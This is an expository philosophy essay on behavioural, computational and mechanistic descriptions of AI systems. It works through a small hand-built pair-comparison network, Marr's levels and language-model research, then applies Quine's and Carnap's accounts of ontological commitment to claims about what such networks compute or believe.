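# Ontological Commitment and Levels of Description in AI Systems

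## One system, three kinds of description

People describe an artificial intelligence (AI) system in at least three ways. A behavioural description covers what the system does in response to inputs, and it may refer to beliefs and goals where the behaviour supports this. A computational description gives the algorithm the system carries out, including its intermediate steps. A mechanistic description covers the internal parts, which in most current systems are numbers inside a neural network, and how they cause the output. Each belongs to a different level of description, which is a set of concepts that draws some distinctions among a system's states and ignores others.

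These descriptions often seem to clash. One person may say that a chatbot reasons about a question, another that it only predicts the next word, and an engineer that it multiplies matrices. Whether these claims contradict each other depends partly on what has to exist for each to be true, which philosophers call its ontological commitment. It also depends on facts about the machine. Researchers with full access to a neural network can read and change any number inside it, whereas neuroscientists have no comparable access to the brain.

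A chatbot contains billions of such numbers, but a network of thirteen units is enough to show what the three descriptions look like and how they can diverge.

### The pair-comparison task

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through a network of that size. Its task, which comes from psychology, is to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. Two diamonds next to two smiling faces get a "yes" because both pairs are equal. A diamond and a circle next to a smile and a frown also get a "yes" because both pairs are unequal. Two diamonds next to a smile and a frown get a "no" because only the first pair is equal.

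The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of the task in 1983, and it became a test of abstract thought because it requires judging a relation between relations. Chimpanzees and children as young as two pass it with some symbolic help. Pigeons and other primates have not been shown to pass it. Some researchers argued that only a system that manipulates symbols could do it, and that neural networks would fail to generalise in the right way.

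Suppose each object is a 0 or a 1. There are then sixteen possible inputs. A table of the sixteen answers, eight "yes" and eight "no", is a complete behavioural description of any system that does the task on those inputs, and we can write it without looking inside the system.

The obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues draw it as a circuit with three identical gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs match and 0 when they differ. This computational description adds information that the table can't provide, because other algorithms produce the same sixteen answers. One of them adds the four numbers and outputs "yes" if the sum is even. It works because an equal pair sums to 0 or 2 and an unequal pair to 1, but it never compares one object with another.

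### Inside the network

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a neural network as layers of interconnected units, loosely inspired by biological brains. Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. While the network runs, its activations change with the input but its weights stay fixed. An automatic procedure called training normally sets the weights by adjusting them step by step to reduce the network's error on examples.

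Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of their small network by hand. Its simple function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into 0. With x1 to x4 for the four inputs, this is the whole network:

| Layer | Activations |
|---|---|
| First hidden layer | h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3) |
| Second hidden layer | k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2), k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4) |
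| Output | y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99 k3 − 0.99 k4) |

An output of 0 counts as "yes" and anything above 0 as "no". The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, which must be a mistake, because with plus signs two unequal pairs would give an output of 1.98, which counts as "no".

The arithmetic is simpler than it looks. At least one of h1 and h2 is always 0, and their sum is the size of the difference between the first two inputs. Call that a, so that a = |x1 − x2|, and let b = |x3 − x4| for the second pair. The second hidden layer then holds the positive parts of a − b and b − a, along with a and b themselves, and the network as a whole computes

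y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

If both pairs are equal, a and b are 0 and so is y. If only one pair is equal, the expression in brackets is a hundredth of the other pair's difference, which is just enough for a "no". If both pairs are unequal, a and b are both 1, that expression is negative, and ReLU turns it into 0. Two runs show this unit by unit.

| | Input (1, 1, 0, 1) | Input (0, 1, 1, 0) |
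|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Second hidden layer | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Sum before the last ReLU | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98 |
| Output y | 0.01 | 0 |
| Answer | no | yes |

The three-step algorithm is visible in these numbers. Geiger and colleagues match its first comparison to units h1 and h2 together. If both are 0, the first pair is equal. Units h3 and h4 do the same for the second pair. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the second hidden layer, which the computational description leaves out.

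The rival procedure, adding up the inputs, does not fit the activity of the hidden units. Every hidden unit stays at 0 on both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), so nothing beyond the input layer could distinguish a sum of 0 from a sum of 4. We can therefore tell from the hidden units which procedure the network uses, which we could not tell from its sixteen answers alone.

The weights also contain information that is missing from the other two descriptions. The network mostly still works on numbers other than 0 and 1, but it goes wrong when both pairs are unequal and one difference is more than 199 times the other. On (0, 200, 0, 1) the output is 0.01, a "no", although both pairs are unequal. The 0.99 causes this error, which can't be predicted from the three-step algorithm because the algorithm doesn't include any sizes.

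The evidence so far comes from watching the network run. A stronger test is an intervention, in which a researcher sets an internal variable to a chosen value and observes what changes. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), h4 is 1 and the answer is "no". If the researcher holds h4 at 0 instead, every unit after it falls to 0 and the answer becomes "yes". The algorithm's answer also becomes "yes" if the researcher overwrites its result for the second pair with "equal". One such match proves little, and showing that a network carries out an algorithm requires matching effects across a whole family of interventions.

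Finding information in a large network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a language model's activations. The model then got worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is evidence that it had been using the information.

The hand-built network is unusually tidy, though. Training tends to spread information over many overlapping units, and Geiger and colleagues warn against expecting a trained network to have a separate group of units for each step of an algorithm.

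### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed the best-known scheme for keeping such descriptions apart. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, and he used a cash register as an example.

Marr called the top level of description the computational theory. It states what a device computes and why. A cash register, for example, adds prices because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier or on whether they are split into two piles, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr pointed out that these conditions together define addition.

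The next level down, representation and algorithm, covers how the device does it. The register might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a column exceeds nine. With Roman numerals it would need a different procedure. The lowest level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register, even though the two have nothing physical in common.

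The name of Marr's top level, the "computational level", often misleads people. That level covers the problem a system solves and the reason for solving it, while the algorithm sits one level down. If a "computational description" means a description of a system's algorithm, it therefore belongs to Marr's *algorithmic* level. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, correctly matches its "computational functional" level to Marr's algorithmic level. It matches Marr's computational level to its own "behavioural" level, the mapping from inputs to outputs.

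That last pairing is only partly right, because a mapping from inputs to outputs gives Marr's "what" but omits his "why". For the input (0, 200, 0, 1), the pair-comparison network outputs "no". A behavioural description records this output, but to call it a mistake, one needs an account of what the network is supposed to compute. Such an account might say, for instance, that only the relation within each pair should count, and not how far apart the numbers are.

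Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, with a wide choice available at each, and he blamed some pointless quarrels on confusion between them. For example, Terry Winograd, who built an early language-understanding program, objected that Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar could not run on a computer. Marr thought this missed the point. The theory specifies the structure of English sentences, not how anyone works it out, and finding an algorithm for it was a separate task.

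Marr still thought that evidence about behaviour could help identify algorithms. Different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits, and he used this to reject his own first theory of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. The same method can be applied to the pair task. If the objects may be 0, 1 or 2, the adding procedure outputs "yes" for the input (0, 2, 1, 1) because the sum is even, but the three-step algorithm and the network both output "no".

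Even the number of levels was open to revision. Marr (1976) had listed four in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, with a separate level between algorithm and hardware for mechanisms such as adders and memories.

### The levels of a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Chatbots are language models trained further on conversations and human preferences. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to these systems and assigns a set of research methods to each level.

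Ku and colleagues place the training objective at Marr's computational level because it is the one thing about the system that its makers specified exactly. A network trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. They report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because "30" appears more often in writing. Its accuracy at decoding a simple cipher was 51% when the message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. These figures come from an old model, but the same kind of explanation applies to newer ones. It derives a pattern of errors from the training objective, without examining the network's internals.

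At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues mostly use experiments borrowed from cognitive psychology. Models that process both images and text easily find a single odd-coloured item, but when the target is a combination of features, such as colour and shape, they get worse as the number of distractors grows. They also mix up which feature belongs to which object. People make similar errors when they must take in many items at once, and the researchers infer that the models, too, process items in parallel using shared features. The inference is reasonable but indirect. Like the input (0, 2, 1, 1) in the pair task, these experiments narrow down the algorithm by testing cases where the candidates give different results.

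The implementation level, in their version, covers artificial neurons and the circuits they form. One method is activation patching, which replaces activations at a chosen place in the network to test what that place does. Researchers have used it to study "induction heads", components that help a model pick up patterns from its input text.

Not everyone would sort the material this way. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, meaning that the boundary between levels is usually a choice that must be justified. Researchers do draw this boundary in different places. Ku and colleagues list induction heads under implementation. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, counts the model's architecture and hardware as the implementation, and treats circuits such as induction heads as evidence about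 the algorithm. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) distributes methods for explaining a model's behaviour across both levels. None of these researchers disputes what the components do, and Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

The top level is similarly loose. The problem a chatbot solves could be predicting text or the problem the user typed in. GPT-4's counting errors make sense only if we consider both, since 29 was the right answer to the user's question but an unlikely piece of text. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model only predicts tokens, and therefore cannot reason, because its first training rewarded predicting tokens. The argument leaves out the later training, and it assumes that the training objective fully describes the resulting system.

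Kelly goes further and claims that researchers who treat language models as sequence predictors, as collections of circuits, or as a new kind of quasi-cognitive system disagree about levels of description, not about facts. That may be right for some of their disputes, but it cannot be a general rule. "The network only computes weighted sums and ReLUs" and "the network compares two pairs" are both true of the thirteen-unit example, if one ignores the "only". But "the network adds up its inputs and checks whether the sum is even" is false of it, and switching to another level of description would not make it true.

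Whether behavioural, computational and mechanistic descriptions of one system disagree about what the system is also depends on what a level is. Kersten, West and Brook, in *Leveling the Field*, read Marr's levels as tools of inquiry, different angles from which to study one thing. They contrast him with the cognitive scientist Allen Newell, for whom a level was "a property of nature". If levels are tools, someone who moves from weights to algorithm has changed the question and may not have claimed that anything more exists. If Newell is right, the pair-comparison network might contain comparisons as well as activations, and a list of only the activations would be incomplete.

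## Working out what a description says exists

A list of the thirteen activations in the pair-comparison network doesn't mention comparisons. Whether the list is therefore incomplete depends on what must exist for "the network compares the first pair" to be true. Perhaps comparisons must exist in addition to the units that do the comparing. Grammar can't settle this, because English verbs are so easy to turn into nouns. "The network compares the pair" can become "the network performs a comparison", where the noun looks like the name of a thing.

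The usual test comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine's *On What There Is* (1948), which starts from an old puzzle. If the name "Pegasus" must stand for something to mean anything, then denying that Pegasus exists means admitting that in some sense he does. Quine solves this with a technique of Bertrand Russell's, which rewrites "The winged horse that Bellerophon captured does not exist" as "either nothing is a winged horse that Bellerophon captured, or more than one thing is". The new sentence is meaningful and true, and no part of it looks like a name for Pegasus.

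Any name can be treated this way, so a speaker can use a name without being committed to the existence of what it names. The commitment must come from words such as "something" and "everything", which logicians call quantifiers, and the variables (x, y) that go with them. Under Quine's criterion, a theory is committed to exactly those things that its variables must range over for the theory to be true.

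### The procedure

Durante (2018), in *Ontological Commitment*, sets out the criterion in three steps. The first is to rewrite the claim in logical notation, making every "there is" and "all" explicit and replacing names with descriptions. The second is to fix what the remaining predicates mean. The third is to check whether "there is at least one K" follows. If it does, the claim is committed to Ks. In later work, Quine put the same test another way, asking whether the theory would be false if there were no Ks.

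In Durante's example, "there are ghosts" is false if there aren't any. "Ghosts are diaphanous" translates to "if anything is a ghost, it is diaphanous", which is true in a world without ghosts because nothing there is a counterexample. Similarly, "every unit that detects deception is in the last layer" is true of the pair-comparison network because it has no such unit.

Predicates don't add commitments of their own. "Some dogs are white" is true only if there are white dogs, but Quine saw no need for a further thing called whiteness. "Some zoological species are cross-fertile" does commit us to species, because "some" applies to the species themselves. Quine held that this commitment stands unless a paraphrase shows that the talk of species was avoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* gives the resulting criterion that a theory is committed to Ks if and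 only if every acceptable paraphrase of it into logical notation is, so one acceptable paraphrase without Ks removes the commitment.

Finding a paraphrase that avoids mentioning a kind of thing can be hard. David and Stephanie Lewis discussed the case of holes in a 1970 dialogue. "There are holes in this cheese" can become "this cheese is perforated", but "there are as many holes in the cheese as crackers on the plate" has no such easy substitute. One can count hole-linings (the cheese around each hole) instead, but then it is hard to say when two linings belong to the same hole. A paraphrase has to work for a whole way of talking, including the inferences people draw in it.

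Inferences can also reveal commitments. "John walked slowly" implies "John walked", and Donald Davidson explained this by saying that both sentences are about an event, a walk, and that the first describes it as slow. By the same reasoning, "the network compared the first pair quickly" is about a comparison. If Davidson was right, a complete list of the events in the network would include comparisons.

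### Commitments, beliefs and concepts

The test identifies what must exist if a claim is true, but as Quine added, "what there is is another question." Two people can agree that a sentence requires inner states of belief, yet one may accept the states while the other rejects the sentence. The argument "talk of beliefs commits us to inner states, so the model has them" is incomplete because it doesn't show that the talk is true.

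The objects a theory requires are also different from the concepts it can express. In *Ontology and Ideology* (1951), Quine called the objects the theory's ontology and the concepts its ideology, without any political meaning. Two theories of the real numbers can have the same ontology even though only one of them can express "x is a whole number". This difference can affect whether a theory is complete, meaning that it settles every question one can state in it. Alfred Tarski proved that a certain theory of the real numbers is complete, and Kurt Gödel's work on whole numbers shows that it would not be if it could express "x is a whole number".

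An engineer might describe the pair-comparison network only by its weights and activations, while a colleague adds the phrase "registers a match", defined as "h1 and h2 are both 0". The colleague has one more concept but talks about the same units. Read the same way, "the network compares the first pair" adds to the ideology of the engineer's description but not to its ontology. Only someone who also wants to count comparisons, or describe them as quick or slow, has a reason to follow Davidson and add events to the ontology.

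### Four sentences about a network

The table applies the procedure to four sentences of increasing difficulty. "The pairs match" means that both are equal or both are unequal.

| Sentence | With explicit quantifiers | What must exist |
|---|---|---|
| The network answers yes when the pairs match. | There is exactly one network here, and for every input, if its pairs match, the network answers yes to it. | A network |
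| Some part of the network represents sameness. | There are an x and a y such that x is part of the network, y is sameness, and x represents y. | A network, a part of it, and sameness |
| The model believes that Paris is in France. | There are an x and a y such that x is a belief state of the model, y is the proposition that Paris is in France, and y is the content of x. | A model, a belief state and a proposition |
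| The model behaves as if it believed that. | For every situation, the model does what it would do there if it believed that Paris is in France. | A model |

The sentence about answering yes doesn't require anything to exist inside the network. It doesn't even require that anyone has ever entered an input with matching pairs, because a claim about "every input" can be true without any such inputs, just as "ghosts are diaphanous" can be true without any ghosts. With "system" in place of "network", the sentence would be just as true of a device that looks up its sixteen answers in a table.

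The sentence "Some part of the network represents sameness" seems to require that an abstract object, sameness, exists as well as the part. We can avoid this requirement by treating "represents-sameness" as a single predicate, much as Quine turned "Pegasus" into the verb "pegasizes". But then, if two networks both represent sameness, we can no longer infer that there is something they both represent.

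A more drastic paraphrase is "some units are all at 0 exactly when the objects in the first pair are equal". This is true of h1 and h2 together, and it removes the reference to representation as well as the reference to sameness. It needn't add the group of two units as a further object if the logician George Boolos was right that "some units" refers to the units themselves and not to a collection of them.

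The paraphrase gives up the idea of misrepresentation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists three requirements for calling activations a representation: they carry information, the network uses it, and they can misrepresent. In the earlier intervention, holding h4 at 0 turned the answer for (1, 1, 0, 1) into a wrong "yes". Someone who talks of representation can explain this answer by saying that the network misrepresented the second pair as equal. Under the paraphrase, the run refutes the rule that h3 and h4 are both at 0 exactly when the second pair is equal, but there is no way to say that the network got the second pair wrong.

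The belief sentence has no explicit quantifier, so its row in the table gives only one possible reading. That reading is close to a proposal by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies to AI agents built on language models. Fodor holds that a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires only if it postulates states that, among other things, have contents we can assess, as we assess a belief for truth. Another reading could treat "believes-that-Paris-is-in-France" as a single predicate of the model, so that only the model has to exist. The choice between them depends on one's theory of belief. Neither reading requires Paris to exist, since a model could also believe that Atlantis is in the Atlantic.

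*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces belief with a broader concept that covers even the representations in a thermostat. This changes the ideology of the description, meaning the concepts it uses, but its variables still range over states with contents. The description no longer implies that the system has a mind.

"The model behaves as if it believed that Paris is in France" doesn't commit the speaker to a belief state or a proposition. It still relies on the concept of belief, since nobody could apply the sentence without knowing how a believer would act. It is also a weaker claim than the belief sentence, because a model might behave this way without believing anything. Suppose the model advises a traveller to bring euros to Paris and also corrects a user who puts the city in Belgium. In Fodor's version, the belief sentence attributes both responses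 to a common cause. The "as if" sentence can be used to group the responses and predict similar ones, which is enough for someone who only wants to predict the model, but it leaves open why they go together.

### Where the criterion goes wrong

Quine distrusted talk of what is possible or necessary, so he needed a version of his criterion that avoids it. The obvious version, on which a theory is committed to Ks if every range of actually existing things that makes it true contains a K, fails for false existence claims. "Some unit in the network stores the sum of the inputs" and "some unit in the network stores today's date" are both false, so no range of actual things makes either of them true, and each trivially counts as committed to everything. Yet the two sentences require different things, and we need to be able to tell what a claim requires before we know whether it is true.

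The natural repair is to consider possible situations as well. Any situation in which some unit stores the date contains a date-storing unit, but it needn't contain one that stores the sum. But many philosophers hold that numbers exist in every possible situation if they exist at all. If these philosophers are right and numbers do exist, this version commits every theory to numbers, including a theory that denies them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a refinement that also considers smaller ranges for the variables. The sentence about the date-storing unit can stay true when we leave numbers out of the range, so it isn't committed to them.

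William Alston (1958), in *Ontological Commitments*, argued that paraphrasing a sentence doesn't let us avoid its commitments. He considered replacing "there is a possibility that James will come" with "the statement that James will come is not certainly false". If the two sentences make the same assertion, anyone who utters the second admits that possibilities exist just as much as someone who utters the first. If they make different assertions, the replacement doesn't show that we can do without the original. Alston remarked that a man who fears policemen would not be reassured to learn that he can say "policemanship is exemplified around the corner" instead of saying that a policeman is there.

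Quine answered that a paraphrase need not mean the same as the original. It only has to serve those purposes of the original that are worth serving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ontological Commitment*, he described paraphrasing as "freely creating an ontology-oriented language" for particular purposes, not as uncovering a hidden meaning. This avoids the dilemma, but whether "the model behaves as if it believed that" is an acceptable paraphrase now depends on whether explaining the model's answers, as opposed to predicting them, is a purpose worth serving. People who disagree about whether models have beliefs are likely to disagree about that too.

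A recent objection rejects the criterion altogether. LeBrun (2025), in *Equivalent Theories and Ontological Commitment*, compares two theories of the geometry of spacetime. One mentions only points and represents a line by two points on it, while the other mentions only lines and represents a point by two lines that cross there. Everything in either theory can be translated into the other, so they plausibly make the same claim about the world. They should then require the same things to exist, but their variables range over different things. LeBrun concludes that a theory's commitments are not simply what its variables range over.

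One might reply that the two theories are not fully equivalent, because one gives a truer picture of reality. LeBrun objects that if scientific evidence, including considerations such as simplicity, gives no reason to prefer one theory over the other, philosophers have no basis for choosing between them.

We could similarly describe the pair-comparison network by listing the sum and difference of the activations of h1 and h2 instead of the activations themselves, and anyone could recover either list from the other. One description mentions two units, and the other mentions a size and a direction. It would be rash to infer which pair exists from the description an engineer happened to write down. Other evidence may favour one pair, but here it is mixed, because the network is built from h1 and h2 while its later layers use only the sum.

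LeBrun also points out that replacing "hole" with "perforation" throughout gives an equivalent theory, so on this view the new word removes no ontological commitment. This suggests testing a paraphrase about an AI system by checking whether the original claim can be recovered from it. "At 0 exactly when the objects are equal" passes as a real change because the idea of misrepresentation can't be recovered from it.

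### When other accounts give a different verdict

On an entailment account, a theory is committed to whatever must exist for it to be true, whether or not its variables range over it. The standard example is "Someone is a parent." The variable needs only a parent as its value, but the sentence can't be true unless there are children.

The word "represents" may work the same way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses theories on which a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Functions come from evolution or, on broader versions, from learning and design. If such a theory is right, "some part of the network represents sameness" implies that the network has a history of training or design. Geiger and colleagues chose their network's weights by hand, which would count as design, but an identical network that came about by accident would represent nothing. Quine's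 criterion does not capture this requirement because the variables range only over parts of the network and what they represent.

An entailment account defines commitment but gives no neutral way to detect it. People who disagree about what exists usually disagree about what follows from what. They may also mean different things by "follows". It can mean that one claim can't be true without the other, or that reflecting on the meanings of the words is enough to show this. Water is H2O, so water can't exist without hydrogen, but nobody could learn this by reflecting on the word "water". If belief similarly turned out to be an inner state, "the model believes that Paris is in France" would require an inner state in the first sense but not the second.

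A truthmaker account usually gives a shorter list than Quine's criterion. It counts only the things whose existence makes a claim true, and its defenders generally restrict these to what is fundamental. If particles arranged in the shape of a chair are enough to make "there are chairs" true, the sentence is committed to particles and not to chairs. Likewise, "a comparison takes place in the network" would be committed to units and their activations, or to whatever more basic things make them up, but not to a comparison. Quine's criterion counts the comparison because it does not distinguish fundamental things from others.

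This difference often affects what people mean by "only". A person who insists that a model "really only multiplies matrices" may mean that the multiplications make every other true description of the model true. In that case, the model could still compare pairs or hold beliefs. The person may instead mean that the model makes no comparisons and has no beliefs, but the multiplications alone don't establish that.

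Truthmaker accounts can also leave out too much. Suppose that elephants must have trunks. Then "there are elephants" requires trunks, but a trunk isn't enough to make the sentence true, so the account omits trunks. It would omit a network's training history for the same reason.

### Whether to believe in useful posits

None of these accounts determines which theories to accept. Quine thought we should accept whatever theory organises our experience most simply, and believe in the things it requires. He and Hilary Putnam are the source of the indispensability argument for numbers: we should believe our best scientific theories, and those theories can't do without variables that range over numbers, so we should believe in numbers.

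The same reasoning applies to AI. If the best explanation of a model's behaviour refers to beliefs, or to features that parts of its activations stand for, and no paraphrase that avoids mentioning them explains as much, we should accept that those beliefs or features exist. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes a related argument that features are real, because the success of explanations that refer to them would otherwise be a miracle.

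Instrumentalists reply that something can be useful to talk about without existing. Kurtz (2013) accepts that our best science can't avoid referring to numbers but still denies that they exist, drawing on the philosophers Jody Azzouni and Stephen Yablo. Azzouni holds that "there is" doesn't by itself imply existence. Yablo compares talk of numbers to figures of speech. Someone who says she has butterflies in her stomach can be saying something true without talking about insects. In Theodore Sider's version, a sentence giving the number of Jupiter's moons is useful because of facts about physical objects near Jupiter, and we need to believe only those facts.

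Quine had anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that physical objects are a convenient myth to someone who believes only in sensations, just as numbers are to someone who believes only in physical objects. So an instrumentalist about features who believes in tables and electrons needs to explain why they treat features differently.

Numbers don't cause anything, so there is a case for being an instrumentalist about them, which means using them in descriptions without believing that they exist. Propositions may be similar. "The model believes that Paris is in France" might use a proposition to pick out a state of the model, as "the parcel weighs three kilos" uses a number to pick out a weight. But the state itself is supposed to affect what the model does, and researchers can test that by changing the state. One can therefore be an instrumentalist about propositions and still believe that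 the states exist.

Alston observed that a scientist wouldn't give up electrons because of a rewording, but would for a theory that did the same work without them. The pair-comparison network has such a theory, since a description of its weights predicts all sixteen answers, and also the mistake on (0, 200, 0, 1), without mentioning comparisons. That description doesn't explain why a network with quite different weights might give the same sixteen answers and respond in the same way to the matching interventions, but "both compare the pairs" does. A realist will take that as a reason to believe in comparisons, while an instrumentalist will reply that it shows only that grouping the two networks together is convenient. Rudolf Carnap, who largely agreed with Quine's criterion, would have questioned whether belief is involved, since he thought that adopting a new kind of variable need not rest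 on any metaphysical conviction.

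## Telling a choice of concepts from a claim about what exists

In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, Carnap (1950) separated the choice to talk about a kind of thing from the belief that it exists, because he thought a question such as "Are there numbers?" could mean two different things. He explained this using linguistic frameworks, which are sets of expressions for some kind of thing together with rules for using them. The framework for numbers includes numerals, the general term "number", variables that range over numbers, and the rules of arithmetic. Anyone who has mastered it can calculate whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred. Carnap called that an internal question. An external question is about the system of entities as a whole, such as whether numbers are real.

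Internal questions can also be empirical. Within the everyday framework of things and events, we can ask whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk, or whether King Arthur lived, and look for evidence. Finding that something is real, in this sense, means fitting it in among other things at a particular place and time. Carnap argued that this concept of reality doesn't apply to the framework as a whole. He suspected that philosophers who ask whether the world of things is real are facing a practical choice about how to talk.

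People can make that choice well or badly, because how efficient a language is for a given purpose is a factual matter, though one of degree. But Carnap denied that a language's success is evidence that the things it refers to are real. He wrote that success only "makes it advisable to accept the thing language." He imagined a philosopher who believes in numbers arguing with one who doesn't, and he couldn't think of any evidence that both would treat as relevant. He regarded their dispute as a pseudo-question until they named some.

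Facts can guide a choice of concepts without forcing it. Every measurement yields a rational number (a fraction), so physicists could leave irrational numbers out of their coordinates without contradicting any measurement. But they would lose ordinary geometry, in which the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 has the irrational length √2. Similarly, three spatial coordinates work well, but Carnap thought four might be advisable if a ball really did leave a sealed box at a séance.

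Carnap distinguished several meanings of "Are there really space-time points?", and we can do the same for "Are there really comparisons in the pair-comparison network?" Suppose we say that a network compares a pair if it has a set of hidden units that are all 0 exactly when the two members are equal. The internal question then has the answer yes, which we learned by examining the units. The question might also mean "Should we talk about comparisons?", which calls for a decision. Or it might mean "How much does such talk help us predict and explain the network?", which has a factual answer that is a matter of degree. Carnap would not recognize a further question about whether the comparisons really exist.

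This tolerance does not extend to internal claims, for which Carnap required evidence. He described a myth as a false or dubious internal claim. "Some unit in the network stores today's date" is a false internal claim. A claim about an AI system can't be defended as "only a way of talking" if it fails by the rules of that way of talking.

### Quine's objection

Carnap needed to distinguish the rules of a language from claims about the world. "Five is a number" follows from the rules of the number framework, so he counted it as analytic, that is, true because of what its words mean. "There are five books on the table" is synthetic, because its truth also depends on the facts.

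Quine (1951), in *Two dogmas of empiricism*, denied that anyone had made this distinction clear. He argued that it doesn't help to define an analytic statement as one whose denial contradicts itself, because self-contradiction, in the broad sense this requires, needs explaining just as much as analyticity does. He held that we test our beliefs against experience as a group, so when a prediction fails, we can revise any of them, including those that looked like definitions.

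Suppose an engineer defines "registers a match" as "h1 and h2 are both 0". She then studies a second network whose weights are slightly off, so that h1 is 0.001 when both inputs are 1. She can keep her definition and report that this network fails to register the match, or she can change the definition to "h1 and h2 are both close to 0". It is hard to say whether her original definition was a rule of language or a theory about how such networks work, and Quine would say that nothing forces us to decide.

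Quine (1951), in *On Carnap's Views on Ontology*, also questioned the line between internal and external questions. If we use special variables for numbers, "Are there numbers?" covers the whole category those variables range over. If the same variables also range over other things, the question covers only part of their range, like "Are there prime numbers?" A choice of notation seems too minor to decide whether a question is about reality or about language. Morris (2023), in *Carnap and Quine on Ontology and Categories*, agrees that Carnap's external questions are all about whole categories, but rejects Quine's claim that the internal answers to such questions are always trivial. The answer about comparisons wasn't trivial, because we had to look inside the network to find it.

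Scholars also disagree about what Carnap meant by a framework. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, discusses Matti Eklund's proposal that a framework is just a natural language such as English. On that reading, talk of beliefs and talk of weights would belong to the same framework, since English contains both.

Carnap and Quine gave similar practical advice, and Carnap quoted with approval Quine's recommendation of "tolerance and an experimental spirit." They differed over what success means. If talk of comparisons keeps helping researchers explain networks, Carnap would call that a reason to keep talking that way. Quine would also call it a reason to believe in comparisons. His objection makes the line between concepts and claims a matter of degree but doesn't erase it, because only some changes to a description alter what we should expect to observe.

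### Schemes that nobody could translate

Carnap's frameworks are easy to explain to outsiders, but Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, thought that some differences between scientists are more fundamental. He used "paradigm" for the concepts, methods and model solutions that a scientific community shares, and held that people with different paradigms sort the world differently. Astronomers before Copernicus counted the sun and the moon as planets, and his followers dropped the sun from the list and added the earth. Kuhn wrote in 1970 that words such as "mass", "element" and "cell" stay in use after a scientific revolution, but that some of them attach to nature differently. He and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend called theories that differ in this way incommensurable, and Kuhn said that scientists in different traditions "live in different worlds."

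Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we can't make sense of incommensurable conceptual schemes. He noted that Kuhn had no trouble describing older scientific theories in modern language. He also argued that we can make sense of different points of view only if we can compare them within a common framework, which incommensurable theories supposedly lack.

Davidson's main argument begins with the link between concepts and language. If we can translate one language into another, their speakers can share a conceptual scheme, meaning a system of concepts for sorting and describing things. A radically different scheme would therefore belong to a language we couldn't translate. If we met creatures whose noises we couldn't translate, we could treat the noises as speech only by crediting the creatures with detailed beliefs and intentions, and we could hardly do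 that without understanding what they said. But this argument might only make "translatable by us" part of the definition of a language, so Davidson looked for some other sign by which we could recognise a scheme without translating it.

Philosophers had often said that a conceptual scheme organises the world or experience. Davidson replied that one can organise only what has parts. A person can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but would be baffled by a request to organise the closet itself, not its contents. And if the speakers of two languages organise the same things, they have enough in common to translate much of what they say.

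Philosophers had also said that a scheme fits the evidence. A theory can fit the evidence we have and still be false, but Davidson thought that a theory which fits all possible evidence is simply true. A scheme different from ours would then be "largely true but not translatable." That makes sense only if we understand truth apart from translation. Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to imply, for every sentence in it, a statement like "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white." If the quoted sentence is in German, the other half has to translate it into English. Davidson took this to be our best account of how we use the concept of truth, and concluded that we don't understand truth independently of translation.

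Davidson then considered languages that we can translate only in part. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl". (Both are two-masted sailing boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands.) He may have made a mistake about the boat, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. To conclude this, you must assume that he shares many of your beliefs about the boat. An interpreter who starts out knowing neither what a speaker means nor what the speaker believes must assume that most of what the speaker accepts is true, a policy Davidson called charity. The interpreter can identify disagreements only when the two agree on much else, and even then has no general principle for deciding whether the speaker has different concepts or different beliefs.

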